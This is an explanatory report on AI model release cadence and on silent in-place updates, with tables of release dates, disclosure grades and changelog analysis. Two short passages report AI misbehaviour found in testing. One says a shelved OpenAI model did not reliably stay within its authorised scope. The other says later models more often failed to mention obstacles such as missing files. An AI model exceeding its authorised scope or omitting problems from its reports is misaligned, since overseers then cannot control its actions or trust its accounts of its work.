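# How often deployed AI models are released and changed, and how often the changes go unannounced

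## What changes when a deployed AI model is updated, and what makes an update silent?

A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a given text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers sell access to these models through chat products like ChatGPT and Claude, and through APIs (application programming interfaces), which let other companies' software send requests and receive answers. Either way, the model runs on machines the provider controls, so the provider can change it at any time without the customer installing anything.

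Developers release new models under new names every few weeks or months. Between releases, they also change what runs under the old names, so the same product gives different answers. Any such change is an in-place update, whether or not the developer announces it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions several groups who need to know about these updates: software developers who do not want a working application to break, researchers who need to repeat an experiment, and regulators who assess a system once and then assume that the provider keeps serving the same one.

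### The path of one message

When someone types a question into a chat product, the software adds a system prompt in front of it before sending it to a model. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions on tone, safety and other matters. A router may pick which of several models will answer. Safety classifiers, separate programs trained to spot risky requests, check the text. In Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, a flagged request is either refused or sent to a less capable model. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the user gets a message about the switch.

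The model itself consists of its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. A setting for reasoning effort affects how long the model works on a question before answering. OpenAI lists seven levels for its API, from "none" to "max"; lower levels give faster answers and use less computation. The model may also call tools, such as web search. The deployed system also depends on the numerical precision of the weights. A provider can save memory and money by storing each weight in fewer bits, which is called quantization. Finally, serving software spreads millions of requests over many chips.

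Abraham and Bucknall (2026) did not try to measure routing, because none of the nine providers they studied reveals in its API responses which route a request took. Their paper, *Silent Updates*, sorts the possible changes into three layers. The model layer covers the weights and their precision. The system layer covers prompts, classifiers, routers, tools and effort budgets. The surface layer covers differences between a chatbot and the API, or a swap of models in the middle of a conversation. They argue that current governance rules apply mostly to the model layer, while many of the changes happen in the system layer.

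The developers' own records contain an example for nearly every part. Most of the examples below come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which cover ChatGPT, and its *Changelog*, which covers the API. The classifier example comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied Claude Fable 5.

| Part | What changed | Name that stayed the same | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
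| Weights | 3 October 2025: new training to recognise users in distress | GPT-5 Instant | OpenAI |
| Router | 3 October 2025: conversations showing acute distress go to GPT-5 Instant, no longer to a slower reasoning model | GPT-5 Auto | OpenAI |
| System prompt | 22 January 2026: a more conversational default personality | GPT-5.2 Instant | OpenAI |
| Reasoning effort | 10 January 2026: less thinking time | GPT-5.2 Thinking | OpenAI |
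| Tools | 28 May 2026: removal of canvas, a feature for writing and coding | GPT-5.5 Instant and Thinking | OpenAI |
| Safety classifiers | June 2026: a new response to flagged requests about building frontier AI | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| Serving software | 3 February 2026: about 40% faster, with the same weights | gpt-5.2 | OpenAI |
| Precision | No dated change, but a difference between hosts: Together AI serves the model in a format called MXFP4, Groq does not disclose its format | gpt-oss-120b | Abraham and Bucknall |

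New weights are the only change that normally brings a new identifier, and then only in the API. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that it does not update the "weights or configuration" of an existing model ID. It also says there that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic around the model can all change, and that such an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a customer notices odd behaviour on a previously stable ID.

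Occasionally, a model gets a separate name only because its safeguards differ. Anthropic sells one model as both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that pair, the two have different levels of safeguards. But this is a product naming decision, and Fable 5 kept its name when its safeguards changed in June.

### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually with a date in its identifier. An alias is a stable name that the developer can point to different snapshots over time.

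For example, OpenAI released a snapshot of its small voice model, gpt-realtime-mini-2025-12-15, on 15 December 2025. The alias gpt-realtime-mini kept pointing to an October snapshot until 13 January 2026, 29 days later, when OpenAI re-pointed it to the new one. Software that requested the alias then received a different model with no change to its own code, while software that requested the October snapshot by its full name was unaffected. OpenAI logged the date, both snapshots and instructions for going back, and in-place updates are rarely disclosed more fully.

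The form of a model's name does not show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. The identifier claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot. Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation, and says it is a common misconception that the dateless names move to the newest version. The misconception is understandable, because in 2025 Anthropic told customers in its *Models overview* that it moved its aliases to each new snapshot, typically within a week of release.

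Anthropic's *Get a Model* documents an API call that customers can use to look up which model an alias currently points to. It is harder to find out which model an alias pointed to on a past date. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked when gpt-4o had begun pointing to its August 2024 snapshot. One reply listed aliases and their current targets, which did not answer the user's question about timing.

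### Two definitions of a silent update

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as any change to a deployed system that materially affects what users experience and comes without corresponding public disclosure. When scoring providers, they use a stricter test, under which a change is silent unless a disclosure ties it to a specific named version and an effective date.

The GPT-5 Instant update of 3 October 2025 was silent under the strict test but not under the general definition. OpenAI announced it that day and explained what it had changed and why. But the announcement named only "GPT-5 Instant", which was the product's name before and after the update, so readers could not use it to tell the new version from the old. "GPT-5 Instant" probably does not count as a named version, since Abraham and Bucknall class a name like "GPT-5" as a product line and not as a version. OpenAI did have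 a more exact label that it left out of the announcement. In its system card for GPT-5.2, a later model, OpenAI compares test results with those of "gpt-5-instant-oct3", evidently the October version.

The strict test also drops the word "materially", so an unlogged tweak to the serving software that no user could notice would count as silent under it, though not under the general definition. This makes the strict test good for auditing paperwork, because a scorer need not judge how much a change mattered, but a poor basis for claims about how often products change noticeably for their users. For those claims, a definition between the two is more sensible: a silent update is an in-place update that materially changes behaviour without public disclosure of what changed and when. The October update is not silent under this definition, even though it lacked a label.

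### Four grades of disclosure

Disclosure also differs in its timing, and here four grades are enough.

The best form of disclosure is an announcement before the update. In November 2023, OpenAI announced in its documentation that gpt-3.5-turbo would point to a new snapshot from 11 December, which gave customers about five weeks to test the replacement. *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies* (2023), a forum post that complains about other parts of the same page, preserves the notice.

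Next comes a note on the day, as with gpt-realtime-mini or the system prompt change of 22 January 2026.

Developers disclose some changes only after making them. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI cut the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at the Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The same update unintentionally reduced thinking time at the Extended setting. OpenAI explained the changes in an entry dated 4 February, 25 days later. It could have announced the Standard and Light reductions on the day, but it could hardly have announced the Extended one, which was a mistake, so an update can be silent without the developer hiding anything.

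The last grade, never disclosed, covers changes that have not been disclosed so far. It is hard to apply because the developer has confirmed nothing, so the evidence has to come from outside. Chauvin and colleagues found statistical signs of change at several providers and wrote to some of them. xAI and the hosting company Fireworks AI did not reply. Two other hosts, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The changes therefore remain suspected.

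A disclosure can be public but buried where few users will see it. Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed in one paragraph of the card that the product would quietly give weaker responses to requests about cutting-edge AI development. This was a feature of a new release, not an in-place update, but a developer could disclose an update the same way. The disclosure's timing earns it the second grade on the scale. It would also pass Abraham and Bucknall's strict test, since the card is dated and names the model. Yet users who got a weakened answer had no sign of it, and few customers read a document that long before using a model. Some people did read the card, since Fortune dates the backlash to within hours of the release.

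So the paragraph counts as disclosure, and calling the safeguard secret would be wrong. But the grades don't show how widely the disclosure was seen. Anthropic notified readers of the card on the day, while everyone else learned of the safeguard when the press and social media picked the paragraph up. Any grade based on a long document should come with a note on where in the document the information appeared.

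### Capability, behaviour and chance

These questions depend on whether behaviour has materially changed, which is different from whether the model has become better or worse. Capability is what a system can do under favourable conditions, while behaviour is what it actually does with a given input. For example, Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model but give different answers to the same question about biology or cybersecurity.

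Small changes in a model's behaviour can break programs that use it, even when the model is no less capable. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models. Some models added explanations when the prompt demanded only code, and one wrapped its output in extra layers of data. A person could still copy out the part they needed, but a program that expects bare code, or data in a fixed format, stops working.

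The January cut in thinking time is harder to classify. The published explanation concerns a setting and mentions no new weights, so in principle the model could still do everything it could before. But ChatGPT users may well have got worse answers to questions that needed long reasoning. Whether that counts as a loss of capability depends on whether one means the capability of the model or of the product.

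Then there is chance. Ask a chatbot the same question twice and the wording will usually differ, even if nobody has touched the system. One cause is deliberate. For each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) the model computes a score z, and the software draws a token at random with probability

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T is a setting called temperature. With only two candidate tokens, scored 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one comes up 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero the draw becomes a certainty. Customers cannot always turn this setting down: OpenAI accepts no custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it released in September 2026.

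The other cause is unintended and remains even at zero temperature. Serving software processes requests in batches, and the scores for one request shift slightly depending on the other requests in its batch. Successive requests may also run on different chips. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025 and recorded the log probability of each likely next token. The values varied from request to request around a steady average.

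One odd answer is therefore no evidence of an update. Chauvin and colleagues treat two services, or one service at two dates, as equivalent only if every prompt produces the same distribution of responses from both. Under this definition, new weights and new chips both count as a change if they shift the distribution systematically. This seems right for a customer whose application has broken, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a safety evaluation of the weights still holds.

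Anecdotes of a model "getting worse overnight" mostly fail this standard. Chishti and colleagues report that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which they take as a hint of a silent infrastructure change. They may be right, but they ran each prompt only three to five times and saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so ordinary randomness explains the result about as well. They acknowledge that new weights, a revised safety policy, a change in serving and chance can all look alike from outside.

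### Why developers update in place

Developers sometimes update deployed models for safety reasons, as with the distress training of October 2025, and sometimes undo updates for the same reasons. In June 2025 OpenAI deployed a snapshot of o4-mini that was meant to improve the length of responses. It withdrew the snapshot less than a week later, after automated monitoring picked up a rise in content flags.

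Many of the other changes respond to user taste. In March 2026, OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.3 Instant to produce fewer teasers like "You'll never believe…". Speed was the reason for both the January cut in thinking time and the faster serving in February. Cost is the least clear motive. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that some providers might quietly serve models at lower precision to save money, or switch to lighter models at peak hours, but they do not show that any particular provider has done so.

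Some updates repair faults. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images, without changing the models' names. OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Any image tests run before the fix had measured a version that was no longer deployed. A few changes happen against the developer's wishes. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. The company blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

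Developers do not always know in detail what an update has changed. Willison (2024) quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who called training "more discovery than invention" and said the company had long wanted to publish notes on how each model differs from the last, but feared giving "false confidence with a shallow story". This is a fair excuse for vague descriptions of new weights, but not of changes to a router, a system prompt or a thinking-time setting, because the developer can record exactly what it changed and when.

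## How often do the leading developers release new models?

Models with new names are easier to count than changes to models that keep their names, because developers advertise new names. But the total depends on which versions are included. In the 75 days after it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI launched one new text model, or seven counting smaller and restricted versions.

### A counting rule

Developers sell models in tiers, with a large and expensive model at the top and cheaper ones below. A release here means a developer offering ordinary paying customers a newly named, general-purpose text model from its top tier. The count excludes lower-tier models, models built only for coding, voice or images, and changes made under an existing name. One model sold under two names counts once, so Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic announced together in *Introducing Claude Fable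 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), count as one release.

Restricted previews do not count as releases either. Google showed Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*) and opened it to everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, went to selected cyber defenders on 28 October, according to NewsBricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026), and to paying customers on 10 November. The two models are 28 days apart whether measured by their previews or their wider releases. GPT-6 Astra is a borderline case because OpenAI gave it to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to subscribers "over the coming days" (9to5Mac, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). That date seems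 close enough to use as its release date.

| OpenAI | Days since last | Anthropic | Days since last | Google | Days since last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, 27 Feb 2025 | – | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb 2025 | – | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 Mar 2025 | – |
| o3, 16 Apr 2025 | 48 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 87 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 | 238 |
| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | 113 | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 Aug 2025 | 75 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb 2026 | 93 |
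| GPT-5.1, 12 Nov 2025 | 97 | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 | 111 | Gemini 4 Argon, 13 Oct 2026 | 236 |
| GPT-5.2, 11 Dec 2025 | 29 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | 73 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 10 Nov 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4, 5 Mar 2026 | 84 | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 Apr 2026 | 70 | | |
| GPT-5.5, 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | (see next row) | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 Jul 2026 | 77 | Claude Fable 5, 9 Jun 2026 | 54 since Opus 4.7 | | |
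| GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep 2026 | 56 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 Sep 2026 | 84 | | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 Nov 2026 | 75 | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 Nov 2026 | 69 | | |

The dates for most of the recent entries come from the developers' own pages. OpenAI keeps a dated list of releases, as does Anthropic in *Announcements*. Two of the older dates appear in the API identifiers gpt-5-2025-08-07 and o3-2025-04-16, both listed in TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). The date for GPT-6.2 Astra comes second-hand from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which is compiled from vendors' announcements.

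| Developer | Gaps | Median (days) | Mean (days) | Range (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 | 75 | 70 | 29 to 113 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 73 | 69 | 27 or fewer, to 111 |
| Google | 4 | 165 | 149 | 28 to 238 |

Anthropic's median is the same for any day in May assigned to Opus 4.8, because the gaps before and after it total only 54 days and are the two shortest in the column.

OpenAI and Anthropic each put out a new top model about every ten or eleven weeks. Google's median of 165 days is much less reliable because it is based on only four gaps, two of them nearly eight months long. It also depends on whether Gemini 4 Neon, launched on 18 November, counts as a top model. Google placed Neon below Carbon in its range, but Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed* reported Google's claim that Neon matched or beat Carbon in early tests. If Neon is counted,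 the median drops to 93 days.

Anthropic also has two borderline cases. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) described the model as near the intelligence of Fable 5 at half the price. Two months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) said that the new model performed at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. The table omits both because they were below the top tier by name and price, but a customer choosing a model might well have treated either as the new best option. Including both cuts Anthropic's median from 73 days to 48.

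### What happens when the smaller models count

OpenAI's releases from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra show the effect most clearly, because OpenAI dates so many of its variants. The seven top-tier releases in that period came 97, 29, 84, 49, 77 and 56 days apart, with a median gap of 66.5 days and a mean of 65. Adding the 75-day gap before GPT-6.2 Astra raises the mean only to 67 but the median to 75, so the median is not a precise measurement.

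The sequence has no GPT-5.3 because OpenAI used that number only for a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and for GPT-5.3 Instant, the quick-answer model in ChatGPT. GPT-5.3 Instant came out two days before GPT-5.4.

OpenAI's release notes list five such variants between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra: GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November, GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March and GPT-5.4 mini on 18 March. Including them raises the number of gaps between releases from six to eleven over the same 392 days, and lowers the median gap from 66.5 days to 36.

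The difference is larger in the autumn of 2026. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that on 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. Counting these releases splits the single 75-day gap in the table into five gaps averaging 15 days.

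Both counts are correct. The top-tier count suits someone who wants to know how often customers can buy a more capable model than any before. A company whose software runs on a small model needs the wider count, as does an evaluator who has to examine every new model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes the two smaller models as trained with methods similar to Astra's, but similar training doesn't guarantee identical behaviour, so each model needs its own tests.

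*The demand for frontier intelligence*, a study of business customers by OpenAI, refers to three new model families in 2026: GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in September. That count is lower than the table's and understates OpenAI's release rate, because it omits all the small models and two top-tier ones, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6.2. GPT-5.4 came out before the study's data begin, and GPT-6.2 only five days before they end.

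### How long a model stays available

Frequent releases also shorten the time older models stay available. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, 119 days after launching it. Existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.3 Instant or a version of GPT-5.4. GPT-5 was available in ChatGPT for 190 days.

API customers can keep using a model for much longer. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5 in the API on 11 December 2026, 491 days after its release. By then OpenAI had released seven top-tier successors. A business that replaces its model only when forced to would skip most of the releases in the table and then face all the accumulated changes at once.

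### Why pooled figures mislead

Headlines about the pace of AI usually pool the releases of many companies. Suppose that k developers each release a model every T days on average. Over a long period of D days, each makes D/T releases, so together they make kD/T. Dividing the period by the number of releases gives the pooled mean gap:

D ÷ (kD/T) = T/k.

Five developers that each release a model every 65 days together release one every 13 days on average. If five more join them at the same pace, the pooled gap halves to 6.5 days, although no developer has sped up. The table above shows the same effect. Its 25 releases in 631 days have a pooled mean gap of 26 days, but no single developer has a mean gap below 69 days.

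Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship releases from seven companies between March 2023 and July 2026. The average gap between releases, across all seven companies combined, fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026 so far. Segreto attributes the short gaps largely to more companies entering the field, and warns against extending the trend, which would give a new frontier model every day by about 2029.

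The mix of companies explains less of the fall since 2024 than this suggests, though. Segreto's pooled gap between releases shrank by a factor of 3.6 between 2024 and 2026. Over the same years, Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days to 29, a factor of four, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 35, a factor of nearly three. Pooling explains why the figure is as low as 8 days, but most of the fall also occurred within the two leading companies.

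The definition of "flagship" matters more, because Segreto's averages for Anthropic match the launch dates exactly if one counts the cheaper Sonnet and Haiku models alongside the top tier. On that count, Anthropic made six launches between 24 February and 24 November 2025, an average of 55 days apart. It made another six between 5 February and 30 June 2026, ending with Claude Sonnet 5 (*Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026), an average of 29 days apart. *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months* (Constantin, 2026) also counts models across tiers.

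### How long a model stays in the lead

Another way to avoid counting minor versions is to count only the models that overtake all others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, combines the results of many tests into a single score, its Capabilities Index. In a 2026 data insight on GPT-4's long lead on that index, Epoch counted 17 changes of leader from February 2024 to June 2026. The median time a model stayed in the lead was about seven weeks.

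This seven-week figure is also pooled, since a model can lose the lead to any developer's release, including its own maker's. It is shorter than the usual ten or eleven weeks between one developer's top models, so a company that buys the leading model will often see a rival's model overtake it before its supplier has a replacement. But it is longer than the pooled gap of 26 days in the table, which suggests that many top-tier releases never take the lead.

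Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) gives a similar series, though a search tool generated the report automatically and nobody reviewed it. The report uses a different index and averages the last five gaps between leading models. That average fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026. Five gaps averaging 16 days cover less than three months, so a few launches close together can produce the low point. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 all came out between 12 November and 11 December 2025.

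Releases also clustered in November 2026, when all three developers released top models within nine days. Averages don't show this clustering, but it matters to anyone who has to test the models, because they have several to test at once.

### Is the pace still rising?

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, suggested in June 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing models faster while other developers were not. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested this by counting major releases since 2023. It found six from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, four from Google, two from DeepSeek and none from Meta in the four quarters to June 2026. Anthropic's annual rate had roughly tripled since 2023, and OpenAI's had more than doubled.

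The table above gives the same six and five for those four quarters. This agreement is reassuring because SwiftAlerts' stated rule leaves a lot to judgement. The rule excludes point releases, but SwiftAlerts counts GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. For Google, the table has two releases and SwiftAlerts has four. SwiftAlerts also describes a sprint by Google in the second quarter of 2026, when Google released no top-tier model under the rule used here.

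In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (2026), the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz counted about 20 releases a month from major developers since November 2025 and called the trend flat. He used the catalogue of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and does not say which variants he treats as separate releases. His count probably includes far more variants than other tallies do. Keenable's report, which draws on an independent release tracker, gives a total of 55 releases from ten developers in the first seven months of 2026, or about eight a month.

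Much of the disagreement comes from the starting date. Keenable reports that releases quadrupled in two years, from 21 in 2023 to 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025. Its 2026 figure, extended to a full year, is about 94, only 12% more than in 2025. Tunguz's chart starts in November 2025, after most of this growth, so the two sources can both be accurate. I would not rely much on the exact totals, which come from an unreviewed report and an investor's newsletter, but they are consistent on this point.

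The choice of tiers accounts for most of the rest. Counting only top-tier models, OpenAI's average gap between releases within each calendar year barely changed, from 72 days in 2025 to 64 in 2026. Anthropic's fell clearly, from 91 days to 55, but the short gaps came early in 2026, and the two gaps after Fable 5 were 84 and 69 days. Lower-tier releases were much more frequent. Between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic launched Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Across all tiers, it released a new Claude model every 22 days on average during that period.

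Segreto gives a reason to expect the pace of top-tier releases to level off. Developers used to save their improvements for one large yearly release and then began shipping them in smaller steps, a switch they can make only once. Halving the gaps between releases again would need something new, such as faster training or research done by AI systems themselves. SwiftAlerts suggests that AI-run research may already be speeding up releases, since engineers at both companies use their own models to build the next ones. It concedes that more money, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same curve, so release dates alone can't show which explanation is right.

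### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic said that they had decided to slow down, but the release dates show surprisingly little sign of this.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, a shorter gap than usual. In August, the company had paused part of its reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). The pause may have delayed the release, but nobody outside OpenAI can know.

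The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra had a more visible effect. Reuters (2026) reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol the next day and GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the report. The gap before GPT-6.2 Astra was 75 days, equal to OpenAI's median, and an October release would have split it into two unusually short gaps.

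The replacement came with stricter safeguards, which OpenAI said also block some legitimate security research. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the GPT-6.2 models more often failed in two tests to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to its coding product to reduce these omissions and said it was still investigating.

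Anthropic's delay affects pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced in November that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He gives better security and alignment as the reasons and denies that any incident prompted the decision (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

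Six weeks is a little over half of Anthropic's median gap, so the delay is not trivial. But it postponed the start of a training run, and the company kept releasing models it had already trained. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. That is a fair complaint, though TechTrenches also notes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

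An earlier case shows that a long delay may not show up in a release table. According to TechTrenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. In that period Anthropic released Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, its fastest run of top-tier models. A developer with several models in preparation can withhold the strongest and release the others at its usual pace. Any effect of the newer delay will appear in 2027, when the model that should have begun pretraining in November is ready for customers.

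## How often do they announce changes under an unchanged product name?

OpenAI lists launches, updates and retirements in its *Model Release Notes*, the main public record of in-place updates to ChatGPT. Between July 2024 and August 2026, it listed 18 dated changes to text models that kept their names. The median gap between these changes was 25 days, a third of the 75-day median between OpenAI's top-tier releases.

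### Eighteen changes in 25 months

The count covers any dated change to how a named text model answers, including changes to its system prompt or thinking time. Several changes on one date count once. A reversal counts as a change because users get different answers after it. The count excludes voice models and new features such as scheduled tasks. It also excludes OpenAI's four revisions of its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave, because OpenAI did not tie any of them to a change in a particular model.

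| Name that stayed the same | Dated changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 12 August 2024 to 12 May 2025 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 5 November 2024 |
| o4-mini | 1 | 6 June 2025 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 1 | 3 October 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant and Thinking | 5 | 10 January to 10 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1 | 16 March 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1 | 28 May 2026 |

The changes came in bursts. OpenAI changed GPT-4o eight times in nine months, then listed only one change to any text model between 7 June 2025 and 9 January 2026. Three of the 18 changes reversed earlier ones: the GPT-4o rollback in April 2025, the withdrawal of the o4-mini snapshot that June, and the repair of a GPT-5.2 thinking-time setting in February 2026.

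Some of these changes were larger than others that came with a new name. On 29 January 2025, OpenAI extended GPT-4o's training data from November 2023 to June 2024, which gave the model seven more months of knowledge, but kept the name GPT-4o. By contrast, OpenAI gave the model it launched on 3 March 2026 a new name, GPT-5.3 Instant, and its description focused on tone, relevance and conversational flow. Three weeks earlier, it had made fairly similar improvements to GPT-5.2 Instant without renaming it.

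Whether a change appears as a release or an in-place update depends partly on whether the company gives the model a new name. OpenAI kept the name GPT-4o through eight changes, but went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in seven months. Some of the growth in releases across all tiers may come from OpenAI giving new names to changes it would once have made in place.

The descriptions vary a lot in quality. On 5 November 2024, OpenAI announced which users were getting an updated GPT-4o mini but didn't say what was different. On 12 August 2024, it reported that ChatGPT users tended to prefer a new version of GPT-4o, but that measuring and describing such improvements was still a research problem. OpenAI didn't disclose what changed in either case, so if the changes were material, both updates were silent even though they appeared in a changelog.

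OpenAI gave 16 of the 18 changes the same date as the entry that reported them. The other two were cuts to GPT-5.2's thinking time. There were probably slightly fewer than 16 same-day notices, because in August 2024 OpenAI wrote that it had already introduced the GPT-4o update, but didn't give the day.

### Five changes to GPT-5.2 in 82 days

Announced changes were most frequent between the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 and the release of GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026. OpenAI's notes list five dates in that period on which it changed GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, or about one every 16 days. The layers in the table come from Abraham and Bucknall.

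| Date | Model | Change | Layer | When OpenAI noted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Thinking | Less thinking time at Standard and Light, and by accident at Extended | System | 4 February, 25 days later |
| 22 January | Instant | More conversational default personality, through the system prompt | System | Same day |
| 3 February | Thinking | Another small cut at Standard | System | 4 February, one day later |
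| 4 February | Thinking | Extended restored to its earlier level | System | Same day |
| 10 February | Instant | More measured tone, with the most important information first | Probably model | Same day |

OpenAI did not say what it changed on 10 February, but it probably changed the model's weights, because the update applied to the API as well as ChatGPT, and API customers normally write their own system prompts. The other four changes were in the system layer.

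The table leaves out changes to the API. One of these, faster serving of gpt-5.2, began on 3 February, the same day as the second cut at Standard, and appears only in the API changelog.

No single setting went through all five changes. GPT-5.2 Instant changed twice, as did the Standard and Extended settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking, while the Light setting changed once. Someone who always used the same setting therefore had at most two changes in 82 days. The figure of one change every 16 days describes the whole product family, which an evaluator would have to track, but it overstates how often the product changed for someone who used only one setting.

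OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant twice, and each version was short-lived. The original ran for 42 days, the version with the new personality for 19 days and the version after the February update for 21 days. OpenAI made the model more conversational in January and more measured in February, so a tester who had assessed its tone at the end of January would have had to assess it again less than two weeks later.

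The Extended setting returned to its original value, so test results from December would have been accurate again after 4 February, though not during the 25 days when the setting was different. So a tester cannot assume that an older result is out of date just because the product has since changed. Only a precise record of the changes would show whether the result applies again.

### One name for two models

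OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026. On 6 August, 28 days later, it gave paying users an updated version under the same name, but only in one part of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe the new version as more reliable on facts and more focused, with a slider for how much thought goes into an answer.

The new version was only for ordinary conversations, which OpenAI had optimised it for. ChatGPT's Work (an agent for longer tasks) and Codex (for programming) stayed on the earlier version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, calls the two versions "July" and "August". The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had the same split.

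From then on, two people using GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT could be talking to different models. Month labels distinguish the models in the system card, but they were not part of the product's name. Someone reporting a fault in "GPT-5.6 Sol" would also have had to say which part of ChatGPT they were using.

This update is missing from the *Model Release Notes*, even though OpenAI added a later entry there on 18 August. It appears in the ChatGPT release notes, a longer log that mixes model changes with new stickers, payment methods and calendar connections. Between 25 June and 30 October 2026, that log has five dates on which OpenAI changed how ChatGPT answers text questions under an existing name:

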